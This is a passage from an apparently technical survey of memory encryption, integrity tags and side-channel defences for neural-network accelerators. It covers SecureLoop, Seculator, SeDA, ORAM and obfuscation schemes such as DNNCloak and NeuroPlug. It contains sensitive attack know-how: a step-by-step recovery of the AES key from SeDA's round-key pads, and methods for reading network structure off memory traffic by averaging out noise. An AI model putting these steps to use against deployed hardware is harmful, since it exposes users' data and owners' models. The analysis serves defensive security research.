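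Larger authentication blocks need fewer tags, but the chip can check a tag only after fetching every byte it covers. If a block extends beyond the tile the accelerator needs, the chip also has to fetch and then discard the rest of the block.

### When blocks and tiles don't line up

Suppose one layer writes an array of two rows and six columns in 1-by-3 tiles, and each tile is stored as a block with one tag. The chip must fetch a whole block to check its tag. The next layer reads the same array in 2-by-2 tiles. Its first tile covers columns 1 and 2 and touches two blocks, so the chip fetches six values to use four. The middle tile covers columns 3 and 4 and touches all four blocks, so the chip fetches all 12 values to use four. The last tile again requires six. In total, the chip fetches 24 values for a layer that needs 12.

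Blocks of one value remove the waste, but the array then needs 12 tags instead of 4. The chip could also split each 1-by-3 tile into a block of two values and a block of one.

| Authentication block | Tags stored | Tags read | Values fetched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three values (a whole tile) | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| Two values, then one | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| One value | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The best block size depends on how large a tag is compared with the data. If a value takes 1 byte and a tag takes 8, whole-tile blocks need the least traffic, at 88 bytes compared with 96 and 108 for the other options. Real tiles are much larger. If each cell of the array stands for 1 KB of data, the tags add very little traffic, and whole-tile blocks need about 24 KB compared with 12 KB for the smallest blocks.

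Convolutions cause the same waste within a single layer. To produce a 4-by-4 patch of output with a 3-by-3 grid of weights, the accelerator needs a 6-by-6 patch of input, and neighbouring input patches share a strip two values wide, called a halo. If the blocks are aligned to one tile, the accelerator has to fetch whole blocks to read the halo for the neighbouring tile. It could instead store the halo twice, but this takes more memory and encryption.

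Another option, called rehashing, is to read a finished tensor back, decrypt it and give it new tags in blocks that suit the next layer. This adds delay and traffic of its own.

### SecureLoop: searching for schedule and blocks together

*SecureLoop*, a design tool that Lee, Yan and colleagues presented in 2023, searches for a schedule and a set of authentication blocks. A designer runs the search before the accelerator processes any data, giving the tool a network and a description of the accelerator, including its encryption engines. SecureLoop builds on Timeloop, an existing program that looks for the fastest way to run one layer on a given chip.

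Every byte from off-chip memory has to pass through the encryption engine, so SecureLoop starts its search by giving Timeloop the memory's bandwidth or the engine's, whichever is lower. Timeloop then favours schedules that suit that bandwidth.

Next, SecureLoop tries every block length for each layer and each kind of data, with blocks running along rows or down columns. Simulating every option would take too long, so it counts the wasted reads with modular arithmetic. If a tile is $w$ values wide and the chip cuts it row by row into blocks of $u$ values, block number $k$ starts and ends in these columns:

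$$L_k = (u k) \bmod w, \qquad R_k = (u k + u - 1) \bmod w$$

The next layer has to fetch the block if the block starts or ends in the part that layer needs, or runs through that part and wraps round to the next row. Counting the values of $k$ that meet one of these conditions is a linear congruence problem, which a version of Euclid's algorithm solves quickly.

Lee, Yan and colleagues give the example of a tile of 30 by 30 values from which the next layer needs only 20 columns. With one tag for the whole tile, the chip must fetch all 900 values to use 600. Dividing the tile into smaller blocks, each with its own tag, lets the chip fetch only the 600 it needs. This takes 60 tag reads if the blocks are 10 values along the rows, but only two if they are 300 values down the columns.

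SecureLoop's last step chooses schedules for the whole network. The fastest schedule for one layer may produce tiles that don't suit the next layer, so SecureLoop keeps the six best schedules for each layer and looks for a good combination. Because ten layers allow about 60 million combinations, the tool uses simulated annealing, which changes one layer's schedule at random and keeps the change if the overall result improves. Early in the search, it also keeps some changes that make the result worse, to avoid getting stuck. Some operations between layers, such as pooling or adding a shortcut connection, need a separate pass that rewrites the data with new tags anyway, so the tool splits the network at those points.

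This finds good schedules but doesn't guarantee the best ones. In MIT EECS's *Accelerating AI tasks while preserving data security*, co-author Joel Emer credits Lee with "very pragmatic ways to make that search tractable".

Lee, Yan and colleagues simulated an accelerator based on Eyeriss, a low-power research chip. It had 168 arithmetic units, a 131 KB on-chip buffer and three compact encryption engines, one each for inputs, weights and outputs. The table gives the running time as a multiple of the time without protection.

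| Network | One tag per tile | Best blocks for each layer | Also tuned across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (five convolutional layers) | 1.44 | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| ResNet18 | 2.37 | 2.28 | 2.25 |
| MobileNetV2 | 14.77 | 10.35 | 9.86 |

The headline improvement of 33.2% is the drop from 14.77 to 9.86 for MobileNetV2. The same calculation gives 3% and 5% for the other two networks. The extra memory traffic fell by between 37% and 94%. Because the last step is random, the MobileNetV2 result varied from 9.76 to 9.99 over five runs.

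Even with the best schedule, protection makes MobileNetV2 almost ten times slower, and tags can't account for most of that.

### The cost of encryption bandwidth

Most of the slowdown comes from the encryption engines. The three compact engines together handle about 4.4 bytes per cycle, while the simulated memory can deliver 64. All three networks were limited by arithmetic before protection was added, but afterwards the arithmetic units spent much of their time waiting for decrypted data.

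SecureLoop's engines use AES-GCM, so each needs an AES circuit for the pads and a multiplier for the tags. The multiplier adds a lot to the area.

| Engine | Cycles per 16 bytes (AES) | Cycles per 16 bytes (tag) | Gates, both circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelined | 1 | 1 | 138,900 |
| Parallel (the compact engine) | 11 | 8 | 18,900 |
| Serial | 336 | 128 | 6,300 |

Three pipelined engines take 416,700 gates, about 35% of the logic in Eyeriss. Thirty tiny serial engines ran about as fast as one parallel engine but took ten times the area.

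Once encryption is the bottleneck, the usual ways of speeding up an accelerator help little. When Lee, Yan and colleagues added arithmetic units to a chip with compact encryption engines, it ran only slightly faster. Doubling the memory bandwidth didn't speed up AlexNet at all. Shrinking the on-chip buffer slowed chips with slow engines, because smaller tiles mean more memory traffic, but it had little effect on chips with fast ones. Designers with a fixed chip area can therefore often improve performance by using a smaller buffer to make room for a faster engine.

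The burden is heaviest on small chips. A hypothetical data-centre accelerator with 3 TB/s of memory bandwidth and a 1.5 GHz clock takes in 2,000 bytes per cycle, so it would need 125 pipelined engines to keep up. Those engines would use about 17 million gates, a small fraction of a chip with tens of billions of transistors. On such a chip, their power draw may matter more than their area.

### Wider searches: Obsidian and S2Loop

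*Obsidian* (Banerjee, Wei and colleagues, 2024) includes two more protections in its search for a schedule, because additional security work can make a fast schedule slow. Traffic shaping makes memory requests follow a pattern that reveals less about the network. Scratchpad clearing erases the on-chip memory so that the next user can't read old data. Obsidian considers authentication blocks from 64 bytes to 4 KB.

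Banerjee and colleagues note that such searches improve performance and energy use but take a lot of time and computation, because there are so many combinations to try.

*S2Loop*, by Strzeszynski, Tong and colleagues, is a successor to SecureLoop with several of the same authors. It criticises two of SecureLoop's simplifications. One is that SecureLoop flattens a tile into a single line of values before cutting it into blocks, which rules out many block shapes. In the paper's example, one layer writes a 12-by-12 array in 4-by-4 tiles and the next reads it in 6-by-6 tiles. SecureLoop uses blocks of 2 by 4, which cause 48 wasted reads and 24 tag reads. Blocks of 2 by 2 divide both tiles evenly, so they cause no wasted reads, though they need 36 tag reads.

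The comparison of 72 extra reads with 36 assumes a tag is no bigger than one value. With 1-byte values and the 16-byte tags that S2Loop uses, the 2-by-4 blocks would add 432 bytes and the 2-by-2 blocks would add 576, so SecureLoop's choice would be better. The argument for flexible shapes still holds for larger tiles, where wasted data outweighs the tags.

SecureLoop's other simplification is to assume that memory always delivers data at full speed. In practice, DRAM delivers whole lines, often of 64 bytes, and a badly arranged tensor wastes part of each line. S2Loop models how the data are arranged in memory. Strzeszynski and colleagues report schedules 1.32 times as fast as SecureLoop's on ResNet18, and estimated running times within 7.3% of those of a circuit design. This makes S2Loop's estimates easier to trust than SecureLoop's, although the comparison was with a design, not a manufactured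 chip.

### Seculator: a pattern generator and one tag per layer

SecureLoop and its successors look for better places to put tags, whereas Seculator removes nearly all tags from off-chip memory. Seculator also generates version numbers in a small circuit, without TNPU's table or a program on the host processor.

The circuit can be small because the version numbers of a layer form a simple sequence. Suppose the accelerator splits a convolutional layer into two image regions, three groups of input channels and two groups of output channels. In each region it works through the input groups one by one, updating the partial sums of both output groups every time. The version numbers of its writes are

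$$1,1,2,2,3,3,\quad 1,1,2,2,3,3$$

The reads of partial sums follow the same sequence without the 3s, because the layer doesn't read its own finished output. For $r$ regions, $c$ input groups and $a$ output groups, Shrivastava and Sarangi write the sequence as

$$\left[1^a, 2^a, \ldots, c^a\right]^r$$

where an exponent means repetition. If the accelerator goes through all regions before it moves to the next input group, each number appears $ar$ times in a row. If it finishes each sum on the chip before writing it, every version number is 1. They found that a handful of such patterns covers the common ways of tiling a convolution, so the circuit needs only the type of pattern and the three counts. The sequence starts again with each layer, so the pad must also depend on the layer and the input, or it would eventually repeat.

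For integrity, Seculator relies on the next layer normally reading the whole output of the previous one. The chip computes a tag for each block as it writes the block, and XORs the tags into one running total for the layer instead of storing them individually. When the next layer reads the data, the chip recomputes the tags, XORs them into another total and compares the two. It can read the blocks in any order because order doesn't change the result of XOR. With 64-byte blocks and 8-byte tags, a 1 MiB tensor would need 128 KiB of stored tags, but the running total takes only 8 bytes.

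Seculator ran 16% faster than its closest competitor in simulations of a 32-by-32 array of arithmetic units with a 240 KB buffer. That competitor must be TNPU, which was 22% slower than an unprotected accelerator. GuardNN, a design from the group behind MGX, had no cache for tags in the same simulator and was 44% slower than the unprotected accelerator. If the 22% and 44% are increases in running time, Seculator is about 5% slower than an unprotected chip and 37% faster than GuardNN. If they are losses of speed, Seculator is about 10% slower than an unprotected chip and 60% faster than GuardNN.

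TNPU and GuardNN both used 64-byte blocks in this comparison. GuardNN also has a variant with 512-byte blocks, but Shrivastava and Sarangi consider it impractical because it forces the next layer to read data in a particular order. Part of Seculator's advantage would disappear against a design whose larger blocks lined up with its tiles.

### Overlaps, repeated reads and shuffled blocks

In SeDA, Xuan and colleagues object that Seculator overlooks overlaps between tiles within a layer and changes of tiling from one layer to the next. Overlaps make the chip check the same data repeatedly. Changes of tiling can cause a more serious problem, false reports of tampering, because the layer that writes the data and the layer that reads it compute different tags if they divide it into different blocks.

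Repeated reads can also hide real tampering. XORing a number with itself gives zero, so if a layer reads a block exactly twice, the two copies of its tag cancel out, regardless of what the block contains. An attacker could replace the block before the first read and leave the replacement in place for the second without changing the total. Any design with XORed totals needs to prevent this, for example by keeping a separate total for each complete pass over the data. This works when a layer rereads its whole input for each group of output channels. With halos, only part of the data is read twice in one pass, so the chip has to track which blocks it has already counted and check their later reads in some other way.

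Xuan and colleagues describe another attack, in which someone swaps two encrypted blocks within a layer without changing the total, because the order of the tags doesn't matter. They prevent it by including each block's address, version number, layer number and position in its tag. The attack works only if the tags depend solely on the ciphertext. An ordinary tag already includes the address, which is enough to make a swapped block fail the check.

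A layer total also requires the next layer to read all of the layer's output. Shrivastava and Sarangi exclude networks that skip data according to its value. If a shortcut connection also carries that output to a later layer, the chip has to keep the total until the later layer has checked the data too.

### SeDA and its 2026 extension

SeDA keeps the XORed totals but chooses the underlying blocks to fit the tiles. It uses tags at three levels. Block tags are the most flexible and stay in off-chip memory. A layer tag combines all of a layer's block tags and is small enough for on-chip memory. A model tag covers all the weights with a single number. The 2026 co-design paper adds a tag for each tile.

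SeDA takes its block sizes from SecureLoop's search, while the 2026 paper uses a simpler rule. In each dimension of the array, a block's length is the greatest common divisor of the length of the overlap between two tiles and the lengths of the parts that don't overlap. For example, two 6-wide tiles that share a strip of 2 have parts of length 4, 2 and 4, so the blocks are 2 wide. The blocks never cross the edge of a tile, so the chip wastes no reads.

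The rule can produce very small blocks, such as blocks of one value for the 2-by-6 array above. Blocks this small would be a poor choice if the chip had to store every tag, but with a layer total they add no memory traffic, only more hashing on the chip. A compiler can avoid most of that extra hashing by choosing tile sizes with a large common divisor.

SeDA and the 2026 paper don't count as independent evidence. SeDA's nine authors all worked on the 2026 paper, along with two others. Both papers use the same two simulated accelerators and thirteen networks, and they report the same slowdowns, to two decimal places, for the designs they compare with. The 2026 paper cites SeDA and extends it with the common-divisor rule, tile tags, a different way of deriving pads and measurements of memory energy.

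Both papers compare their design with SGX-style protection and MGX, each with 64-byte and 512-byte blocks. The comparison with MGX matters most here because MGX already removes the overhead of version numbers.

| Design | Slowdown, server | Slowdown, edge | Extra memory energy, server | Extra memory energy, edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX, 64-byte blocks | 10.93% | 10.95% | 13.8% | 12.9% |
| MGX, 512-byte blocks | 4.28% | 2.90% | 8.9% | 9.9% |
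| SeDA and the 2026 design | Under 1% | Almost none | Under 1.6% | Under 1.6% |

Extra memory traffic was 0.12% on the server accelerator and 0.03% on the edge one, even though the simulation kept the layer tags in off-chip memory. MGX with 64-byte blocks added about 12.5%.

Xuan and colleagues give SeDA's improvement as 12.26% and 12.29%, which matches its gain in speed over MGX with 64-byte blocks. Over MGX with 512-byte blocks, the gain is about 4% on the server accelerator and 3% on the edge one. The 87.6% improvement in energy efficiency that Xuan and colleagues claimed in 2026 matches the drop in extra memory energy from 12.9% to 1.6%. The total energy for memory accesses falls by only 10%.

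Neither paper simulates SecureLoop, TNPU or Seculator. The criticism of Seculator is right about how XORed tags behave, but nobody has measured how much time or traffic SeDA saves over Seculator.

### Several pads from one AES engine

SeDA also tries to use less encryption hardware. According to Xuan and colleagues, Seculator uses four engines in parallel to make the four pads for a 64-byte block. SeDA uses one engine and turns its output into several pads.

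Using the same pad for all four 16-byte pieces would be unsafe. Many values in a DNN are zero, so the most common ciphertext in a block is probably the encryption of zeros, which is the pad itself. An attacker who spots it can decrypt the rest of the block.

SeDA gives each piece a different pad with the help of AES's round keys. AES scrambles its input in several rounds, each with its own key, and derives these round keys from the main key $K$ by a public procedure. The engine has them available anyway. The pad for piece $i$ is

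$$\text{pad}_i = \text{AES}_K(\text{address} \,\|\, \text{version number}) \oplus k_i$$

where $k_i$ is a round key. This takes only a few XOR gates per extra pad, so the area and power of the encryption unit stay nearly constant as the bandwidth grows.

Xuan and colleagues defend the method on the grounds that AES output looks random and still looks random after an XOR with a fixed secret value. That is true of each pad on its own. But an attacker sees all the pieces of a block together, and the AES output is the same in all of them. XORing two pads cancels it:

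$$\text{pad}_1 \oplus \text{pad}_2 = k_1 \oplus k_2$$

The value $k_1 \oplus k_2$ is the same for every block in memory, whatever its address or version number. If an attacker finds one block whose first two pieces are both zero, XORing their ciphertexts gives $k_1 \oplus k_2$. The attacker can then compute the XOR of the first two pieces of every other block, and can read one piece wherever the other is zero. Proper counter mode prevents this by using a fresh AES output for each piece.

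With AES-128 and consecutive round keys, the attacker can go further and recover $K$. A round key has four 4-byte words, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. The words of the next round key are

$$A' = A \oplus g(D), \quad B' = B \oplus A', \quad C' = C \oplus B', \quad D' = D \oplus C'$$

where $g$ is a public function that anyone can reverse. XORing the two round keys word by word therefore gives $g(D)$, $A'$, $B'$ and $C'$. Reversing $g$ gives $D$, and $D \oplus C'$ gives $D'$. The attacker now has a complete round key and can run the public procedure backwards to get $K$.

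SeDA's pseudocode assigns the round keys to the pieces in order, so neighbouring pieces get consecutive round keys. An attacker who knows 32 bytes of data in the right place could then decrypt everything encrypted under the same key. A user who can watch the memory could use their own input image as the known data, so the data don't have to be zeros.

SeDA can optionally produce more pads by deriving the round keys from $K \oplus (\text{address} \,\|\, \text{version number})$, but this doesn't help. An attacker can recover that value with the same steps and then compute $K$, since the address and version number aren't secret.

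The 2026 version XORs the AES output with randomly chosen combinations of round keys. AES-128 has 1,024 such combinations. For many choices, this blocks the direct route to $K$. But the chip must use the same combination when it reads the data back. If it uses a fixed set of combinations, the XOR of two pads is again the same for every block, and the first leak remains. If the combinations vary from block to block, the XOR of two pads can still take only 1,024 values. Blocks full of zeros would reveal these values one by one, and some of them are the XOR of two consecutive round keys.

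Xuan and colleagues also argue that known related-key attacks on AES don't apply, because $K$ stays secret, the round keys only make pads, and every pad includes the address and version number. This doesn't affect the calculation above, which doesn't rely on a weakness in AES. The address and version number are the same for all pieces of a block, so they cancel out along with the AES output.

The security argument for counter mode therefore no longer applies to the derived pads. A chip can still use the block sizes and layer tags with ordinary AES engines. The reported slowdowns come from simulated memory traffic, so they should hold for such a chip if it has enough engines, but the savings in area and power don't hold.

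### Finding tampering only at the end of a layer

With a tag for each block, the chip can reject an altered block before using it. With a layer tag, it detects tampering only after reading the whole tensor, when it has already used the altered data in its calculations. A model tag delays detection until the end of the inference.

The final output can still be safe if the chip holds it back until every total matches. The delay matters more when a system acts on partial results, such as a car's controller that starts to brake before the network has finished. It would have to wait, or go back to finer tags for the layers that feed it.

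Late detection also makes errors more work to recover from. If a block tag fails, the chip can fetch just that block again. A failed layer total doesn't identify the bad block, so the chip has to repeat the layer, or the whole inference if it uses a model tag. In a network of 50 equally long layers, one flipped bit means repeating 2% of an inference with layer tags and up to all of it with a model tag. An attacker who can flip a bit in every run could stop the accelerator from ever finishing, though such an attacker can usually block the computation under any scheme.

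Confidentiality can also suffer if the accelerator's behaviour depends on its data. Counter mode lets an attacker flip chosen bits of the data. If the accelerator skips zeros, the attacker could then watch how the memory traffic changes before the check fails. An accelerator with a completely fixed schedule doesn't leak this way, because it makes the same memory accesses whatever the data are.

When the chip repeats a layer after a failed check, it must also use new version numbers. The failed run has already written some of its output to memory, so encrypting different output at the same addresses with the same version numbers would reuse the pads. A design that computes version numbers from the schedule alone would repeat them, so it also has to count the attempts.

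## Hiding the network's structure from an observer of memory traffic

Encryption and authentication tags protect the data an accelerator keeps in DRAM but leave the addresses exposed, because an ordinary DRAM chip needs unencrypted addresses to find the data. Anyone watching the memory bus can therefore see which addresses the accelerator uses, whether each request is a read or a write, how many bytes move, and when.

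### What the traffic gives away

Besides the layer boundaries and the location of the weights, memory traffic gives away much about each layer's shape. Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024), in *NeuroPlug*, list four quantities that an observer can measure:

- Volume is the number of bytes a layer moves, which gives the sizes of its tensors.
- Distance is the number of bytes that move between a write and the next read of the same address. It grows with the size of the layer.
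- Count is how often the accelerator reads the same byte. An accelerator may read its input again for each group of output channels, so the count hints at how many channels there are.
- Time grows with the number of multiplications.

An observer can turn these sizes into shapes by simple division. Suppose a layer reads 150,528 bytes of input and 1,728 bytes of weights and writes 3,211,264 bytes, with one byte per value. If the input is a square colour image with three channels, each side has 224 pixels. If the output has the same height and width, it has 64 channels, and the weights must form 3-by-3 grids. The observer then also knows that the next layer has 64 input channels.

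Several shapes often fit the observed traffic. *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, by Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, describes an attack that narrows the list by running time, then by briefly training each remaining candidate to see which reach a decent accuracy. Published attacks have recovered the architecture in this way, sometimes as a short list of candidates. On accelerators that leave out zeros, the traffic also depends on the data, and attackers have used that to learn about the weights.

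With a fixed schedule, the addresses are the same for every input, so they reveal the network's structure but not the user's data. Ordinary processors can leak information about the data too. *Privado* (2018), which presents a system for running networks inside a processor's TEE, reports an attack that used memory access patterns to predict encrypted inputs. It was right for 97% of handwritten digits and 71% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection.

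A defence for accelerators therefore needs to hide only a few numbers per layer. But those numbers stay the same in every run, so an attacker can measure them as often as necessary.

### Oblivious RAM and its price

Oblivious RAM, the general remedy, keeps moving data around so that the addresses an observer sees reveal nothing about the ones the program requested. Path ORAM, a design from 2013, keeps the data in a binary tree of buckets, each typically with room for four blocks. The chip assigns every block to a random leaf and stores it somewhere on the path from the root to that leaf. To read or write one block, the chip fetches every bucket on the path, assigns the block to a new random leaf, re-encrypts everything and writes the path back. The observer sees the chip read and rewrite a random path each time, whichever block it needed.

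A gigabyte of data splits into about 16.8 million 64-byte blocks, which need a tree with 25 levels. Each access then reads 100 blocks and writes 100, so the chip moves 12,800 bytes to obtain 64. Keeping the top of the tree on the chip would reduce this somewhat. The table of leaves would take about 50 MB, more than most accelerators can hold. The chip therefore has to look up the leaf in a second, smaller tree first, which adds delay.

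Even at this price, the number of accesses and their timing remain visible.

### Shuffling, splitting and dummy traffic

Lee and colleagues also cite several schemes with lower overhead that hide only the layer boundaries and tensor sizes. Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava proposed one in 2019 that shuffles a layer's data in memory before the accelerator uses it. The observer can see which addresses were shuffled but can't tell which data ended up where. The scheme also places tensors at random addresses and adds dummy accesses.

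Liu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that scheme, say in their survey that it makes far fewer memory accesses than Oblivious RAM and that the number of structures the attacker must consider grows exponentially. They give no figures for traffic, running time, or the accuracy of a network that an attacker rebuilt from the shuffled traffic.

DNNCloak, which Che and Wang published in 2022, splits a layer into smaller ones so that the observer counts too many layers. It changes the layers' apparent sizes by keeping part of a result on the chip or by adding dummy requests. It also makes each part of a split layer read the previous part's output and write it back along with its own, which imitates the normal pattern of one layer reading what another wrote.

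Suppose an accelerator combines these methods on two layers. Layer 1 reads a 64 KB input and 16 KB of weights and writes 96 KB. Layer 2 reads those 96 KB and 32 KB of weights and writes 48 KB. Without protection, the accelerator moves 352 KB in total. To hide this structure, it splits each layer in two and pads the first layer's output with 16 KB of junk.

| Step | Necessary traffic | Added traffic | Apparent layer |
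|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Reads 64 KB of input and 8 KB of weights, writes 48 KB | None | 64 KB in, 48 KB out |
| 1b | Reads 8 KB of weights, writes 48 KB | Reads 48 KB from step 1a and writes it back, writes 16 KB of junk | 48 KB in, 112 KB out |
| 2a | Reads 96 KB of input and 16 KB of weights, writes 24 KB | Reads 16 KB of junk | 112 KB in, 24 KB out |
| 2b | Reads 16 KB of weights, writes 24 KB | Reads 24 KB from step 2a and writes it back | 24 KB in, 48 KB out |

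The added traffic is 176 KB, or 50%. The observer sees four layers instead of two, and the real 96 KB tensor never appears at its true size.

This only works if the chip can hold each layer's input from one step to the next. Otherwise it has to fetch the 64 KB and the padded 112 KB again, which brings the total to 704 KB, twice the original traffic. The repeated reads also suggest that the two steps belong together. The timing may also reveal the split, because the dummy traffic involves no arithmetic.

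Shrivastava and Sarangi describe another weakness in DNNCloak. Steps 1b and 2b write back unchanged data, which an observer can recognise and discard as fake. They say the attack works even on encrypted memory. That is true of AES-XTS, the mode TNPU uses, but not of counter mode, which gives rewritten data a new ciphertext, as Shrivastava and Sarangi pointed out when they presented Seculator. DNNCloak should therefore withstand this attack if the accelerator computes version numbers as MGX or Seculator does.

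### Running a different network with the same answers

The owner of a network can also change the network itself. A convolutional layer whose weights copy its input to its output adds depth without changing the result. Extra channels filled with zeros add width, and a shortcut multiplied by zero adds a connection. An attacker who reads the structure off the memory bus recovers the altered structure.

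NeurObfuscator (Li and colleagues, 2021) combines eight such strategies to make the visible structure as different as possible from the real one. Zhou, Ren and Xu (2022) noticed in *ObfuNAS* that this can help the thief. In one of their examples, the owner's network classified 77.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while a disguised structure chosen only for being different reached 93.02% after training.

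Their own method disguises the network using an evolutionary search, which alters the network in many ways, estimates how accurate each version would be if a thief trained it, and keeps the least accurate one within a limit on added computation. They assume a strong attacker who extracts the visible structure perfectly and trains it on similar data as skilfully as the owner would, but who doesn't get the weights.

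| Networks | Thief's accuracy against owner's, ObfuNAS | Added computation | Thief's accuracy against owner's, NeurObfuscator | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight for ImageNet | 0.37 points lower to 0.16 higher | 12–39% | 0.18 to 0.63 points higher | 39–79% |
| Three for CIFAR-10, from NAS-Bench-101 | 0.73 to 2.61 points lower | 0–14% | 0.14 points lower to 2.50 higher | 19–437% |
| Four for CIFAR-10, from NAS-Bench-301 | 1.01 to 1.35 points lower | 20–50% | At most 0.05 points lower | 2–6% |

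The comparison leaves out two of NeurObfuscator's strategies, which change how a program runs on the hardware. Also, a model predicted the accuracies in the last row. Even so, ObfuNAS is clearly better at keeping the thief from gaining accuracy.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs and the most realistic of these tests, the defence made the attacker's network almost no worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the shortcut connections in these networks make even the enlarged versions easy to train. Lee and colleagues summarise this group of defences as leaving the attacker with a worse network than the original, but the ImageNet results don't support that.

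The losses on CIFAR-10 could also shrink against a thief who knows the method. Two of the three NAS-Bench-101 disguises consist only of added shortcuts. The simulated thief trains the structure as found, but a real one could remove suspicious shortcuts one at a time, retraining after each removal. That would take more computing time, but far less than searching for a good structure from scratch.

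### Averaging out the noise

Shrivastava and Sarangi reduce all these defences to one formula:

$$Y = X + N$$

The observer measures $Y = X + N$, where $X$ is the true quantity, such as the size of a tensor, and $N$ is what the defence adds. If $N$ changes from run to run, the attacker can repeat the measurement and take the smallest result. With noise spread evenly between 0 and 8,000 bytes, the smallest of 1,000 measurements will typically be within about 8 bytes of $X$. The attacker can also discard dummy writes that no later layer reads, which is how Shrivastava and Sarangi say they defeated the 2019 shuffling scheme.

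If $N$ never falls to zero, the attacker needs to know its average or its minimum. A designer might build that number into the chip and keep it secret, but an insider could leak it. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a basic rule of cryptography, a system should stay secure even when everything except the key is public.

An observer can narrow the search further with general knowledge of neural networks. Suppose the observer measures 155,000 bytes for a square colour image and knows only that up to 8,000 of them are noise. The true size must be three times a square number, so only images with sides of 222 to 227 pixels fit, and 224 is a standard size.

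Shrivastava and Sarangi say that they used such methods to break all six earlier defences they examined, with at most 60,000 runs, which they estimate would take 8 to 10 hours on a real chip. They were promoting a rival design, and their case against ObfuNAS is weaker than their case against the other five. Repeated measurement reveals only the structure that the accelerator actually runs, which Zhou and colleagues assume the attacker already has. The attacker still has to work out what the owner added, which differs from network to network.

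Another attack, *NeuroUnlock* (2022), is designed to recover the original structure of an obfuscated network. A defence that fools an attacker who doesn't suspect obfuscation may fail against one who does. Oblivious RAM doesn't have this problem, because its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows how it works.

### Seculator+ and padding to a common size

The base version of Seculator leaves the memory addresses visible. Seculator+ pads every layer with junk data to hide the layer's real size. Shrivastava and Sarangi also mention running a dummy network between stretches of real work.

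Junk data adds relatively little overhead in Seculator because it requires extra traffic and arithmetic but no stored version numbers or tags. Shrivastava and Sarangi widened a base layer of 32 by 32 by 3 values in five steps, up to 192 by 192 by 3. They plot the running times without listing them and conclude that Seculator scales better than the designs they compared it with. They call the overhead modest, but that is hard to reconcile with the largest layer having 36 times as many values as the base layer. They measured only speed and didn't try to recover a widened network's structure.

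Padding can resist repeated measurement if it brings different networks to the same size. If an owner pads several networks to the same number of layers, tensor sizes, order of accesses and timing, their traffic is identical, and an attacker cannot tell them apart however many measurements they take. In the formula, $N$ is always the difference between $X$ and a fixed total, so $Y$ never changes. Even an attacker who knows the total and the padding rule learns only that the real network fits within that total.

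This comes close to the guarantee of Oblivious RAM, but a small network then uses as many resources as the largest one. A compromise is to pad each tensor to the next power of two, which at most doubles its size. If tensors range from 16 KB to 16 MB, the observer learns only which of about ten sizes each one has. Over many layers, that may still be enough to recognise a well-known network. *DNN-Alias* (2023) applies a related idea within a single network. Attackers can learn to recognise layers by the bytes and clock cycles each one uses, so DNN-Alias balances these across layers to make the layers harder to tell apart.

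### NeuroPlug: compression as a disguise

NeuroPlug adds a factor to the formula:

$$Y = CX + N$$

$C$ is the fraction of a layer's original size that remains after compression. The accelerator treats a layer's tiles as one long line, compresses them and packs them into 60 KB bins, leaving some space empty. It spends the same time on every bin. The noise settings are part of the encrypted model rather than the chip, so the owner can change them. An attacker who removes $N$ still has to guess $C$ for each layer, and can check a guess only by training a complete network.

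Shrivastava and Sarangi measure the protection by counting the guesses needed by an attacker who tries the most likely sizes first. Multiplying the counts for all layers gives about $10^{26}$ guesses for AlexNet, $10^{70}$ for VGG16 and $10^{196}$ for ResNet18. These numbers depend on the assumption that the attacker knows compression shrinks layers by a factor of between 1.5 and 40. Shrivastava and Sarangi also count only the exact structure as a success, although the ImageNet results for ObfuNAS show that an attacker can do well with the wrong one. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on neural network hardware, Potluri and Koushanfar list the trade-off between an attacker's effort and the accuracy of the copy as an open problem.

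In simulation, DNNCloak was 15.48% slower than NeuroPlug, and NeurObfuscator's methods performed 1.8 times worse. Much of NeuroPlug's lead probably comes from compression. An accelerator that only compressed its data ran 2.52 times as fast as one without compression, and DNNCloak compresses only the weights. An unprotected chip can compress its data too, so the fair way to measure NeuroPlug's slowdown is to compare it with a chip that only compresses its data.

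Shrivastava and Sarangi acknowledge that an observer can still tell that a network has shortcut connections, though it is hard to tell where they start. Compression may also create a new leak, because how much a layer's output shrinks depends on the user's input, so the amount of traffic can vary from one image to the next. Dummy data and empty space make these differences harder to see, but the security analysis covers only the network's structure. A hospital running a well-known public network would gain little from hiding the network's structure, and compression might reveal something about its patients.

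### Language models and the choice of experts

Shrivastava and Sarangi left language models out of their results, partly because networks that large have too many possible structures for an attacker to search. But the structures of many language models are public, so their memory traffic matters more for what it reveals about the user. An observer can estimate how many tokens the accelerator generated by counting how often it reads through the weights.

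Mixture-of-experts models could reveal much more. If each layer picks 8 of 256 experts for a token, there are about $4 \times 10^{14}$ possible choices, or 48 bits of information. Over 60 layers, this is about 2,900 bits per token, while 17 bits are enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of 128,000. The choices are far from independent, so the real leakage must be much smaller than 2,900 bits, but it could still be enough to narrow down what the user wrote. Neither encrypting the weights nor hiding the network's structure prevents this leakage.

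The accelerator could read all 256 experts every time instead of only the eight it needs. For a single user, this would multiply expert traffic by 32 and make the network far too slow on a phone. Oblivious RAM would move even more data. With one expert per block, its tree would have nine levels with four blocks read at each level, so fetching eight experts would mean reading 288 blocks and writing 288 back.

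Hiding the choice of experts adds proportionally less traffic on a busy server. If the server processes 64 tokens from different users together, and the experts chosen for them are independent and evenly spread, it needs about 87% of the experts in each layer. Reading the rest adds only about 15% to the expert traffic and hides the choice completely, as long as the order and timing of the reads are also fixed. Real choices are less even, so the extra traffic would be somewhat higher, and it would rise sharply whenever the server had few requests to process.

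## Encrypting or scrambling only part of the weights

Computed version numbers and well-chosen authentication blocks remove most of the extra memory traffic, but every byte still has to pass through an encryption engine. Selective encryption reduces that work by leaving some of the data unencrypted. It assumes that some weights matter much more than others, so that a thief who gets only the unimportant ones has a useless copy. Lee and colleagues describe several such schemes, one of which encrypts as few as 20 weights per layer of ResNet-101, a large image classifier.

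Twenty missing weights per layer may ruin a network's answers, but this only stops a thief who uses the copy as it is. A thief can also retrain the network to fill in the missing weights, so a fair test of protecting only some weights has to include retraining.

### SEAL: encrypting the larger half

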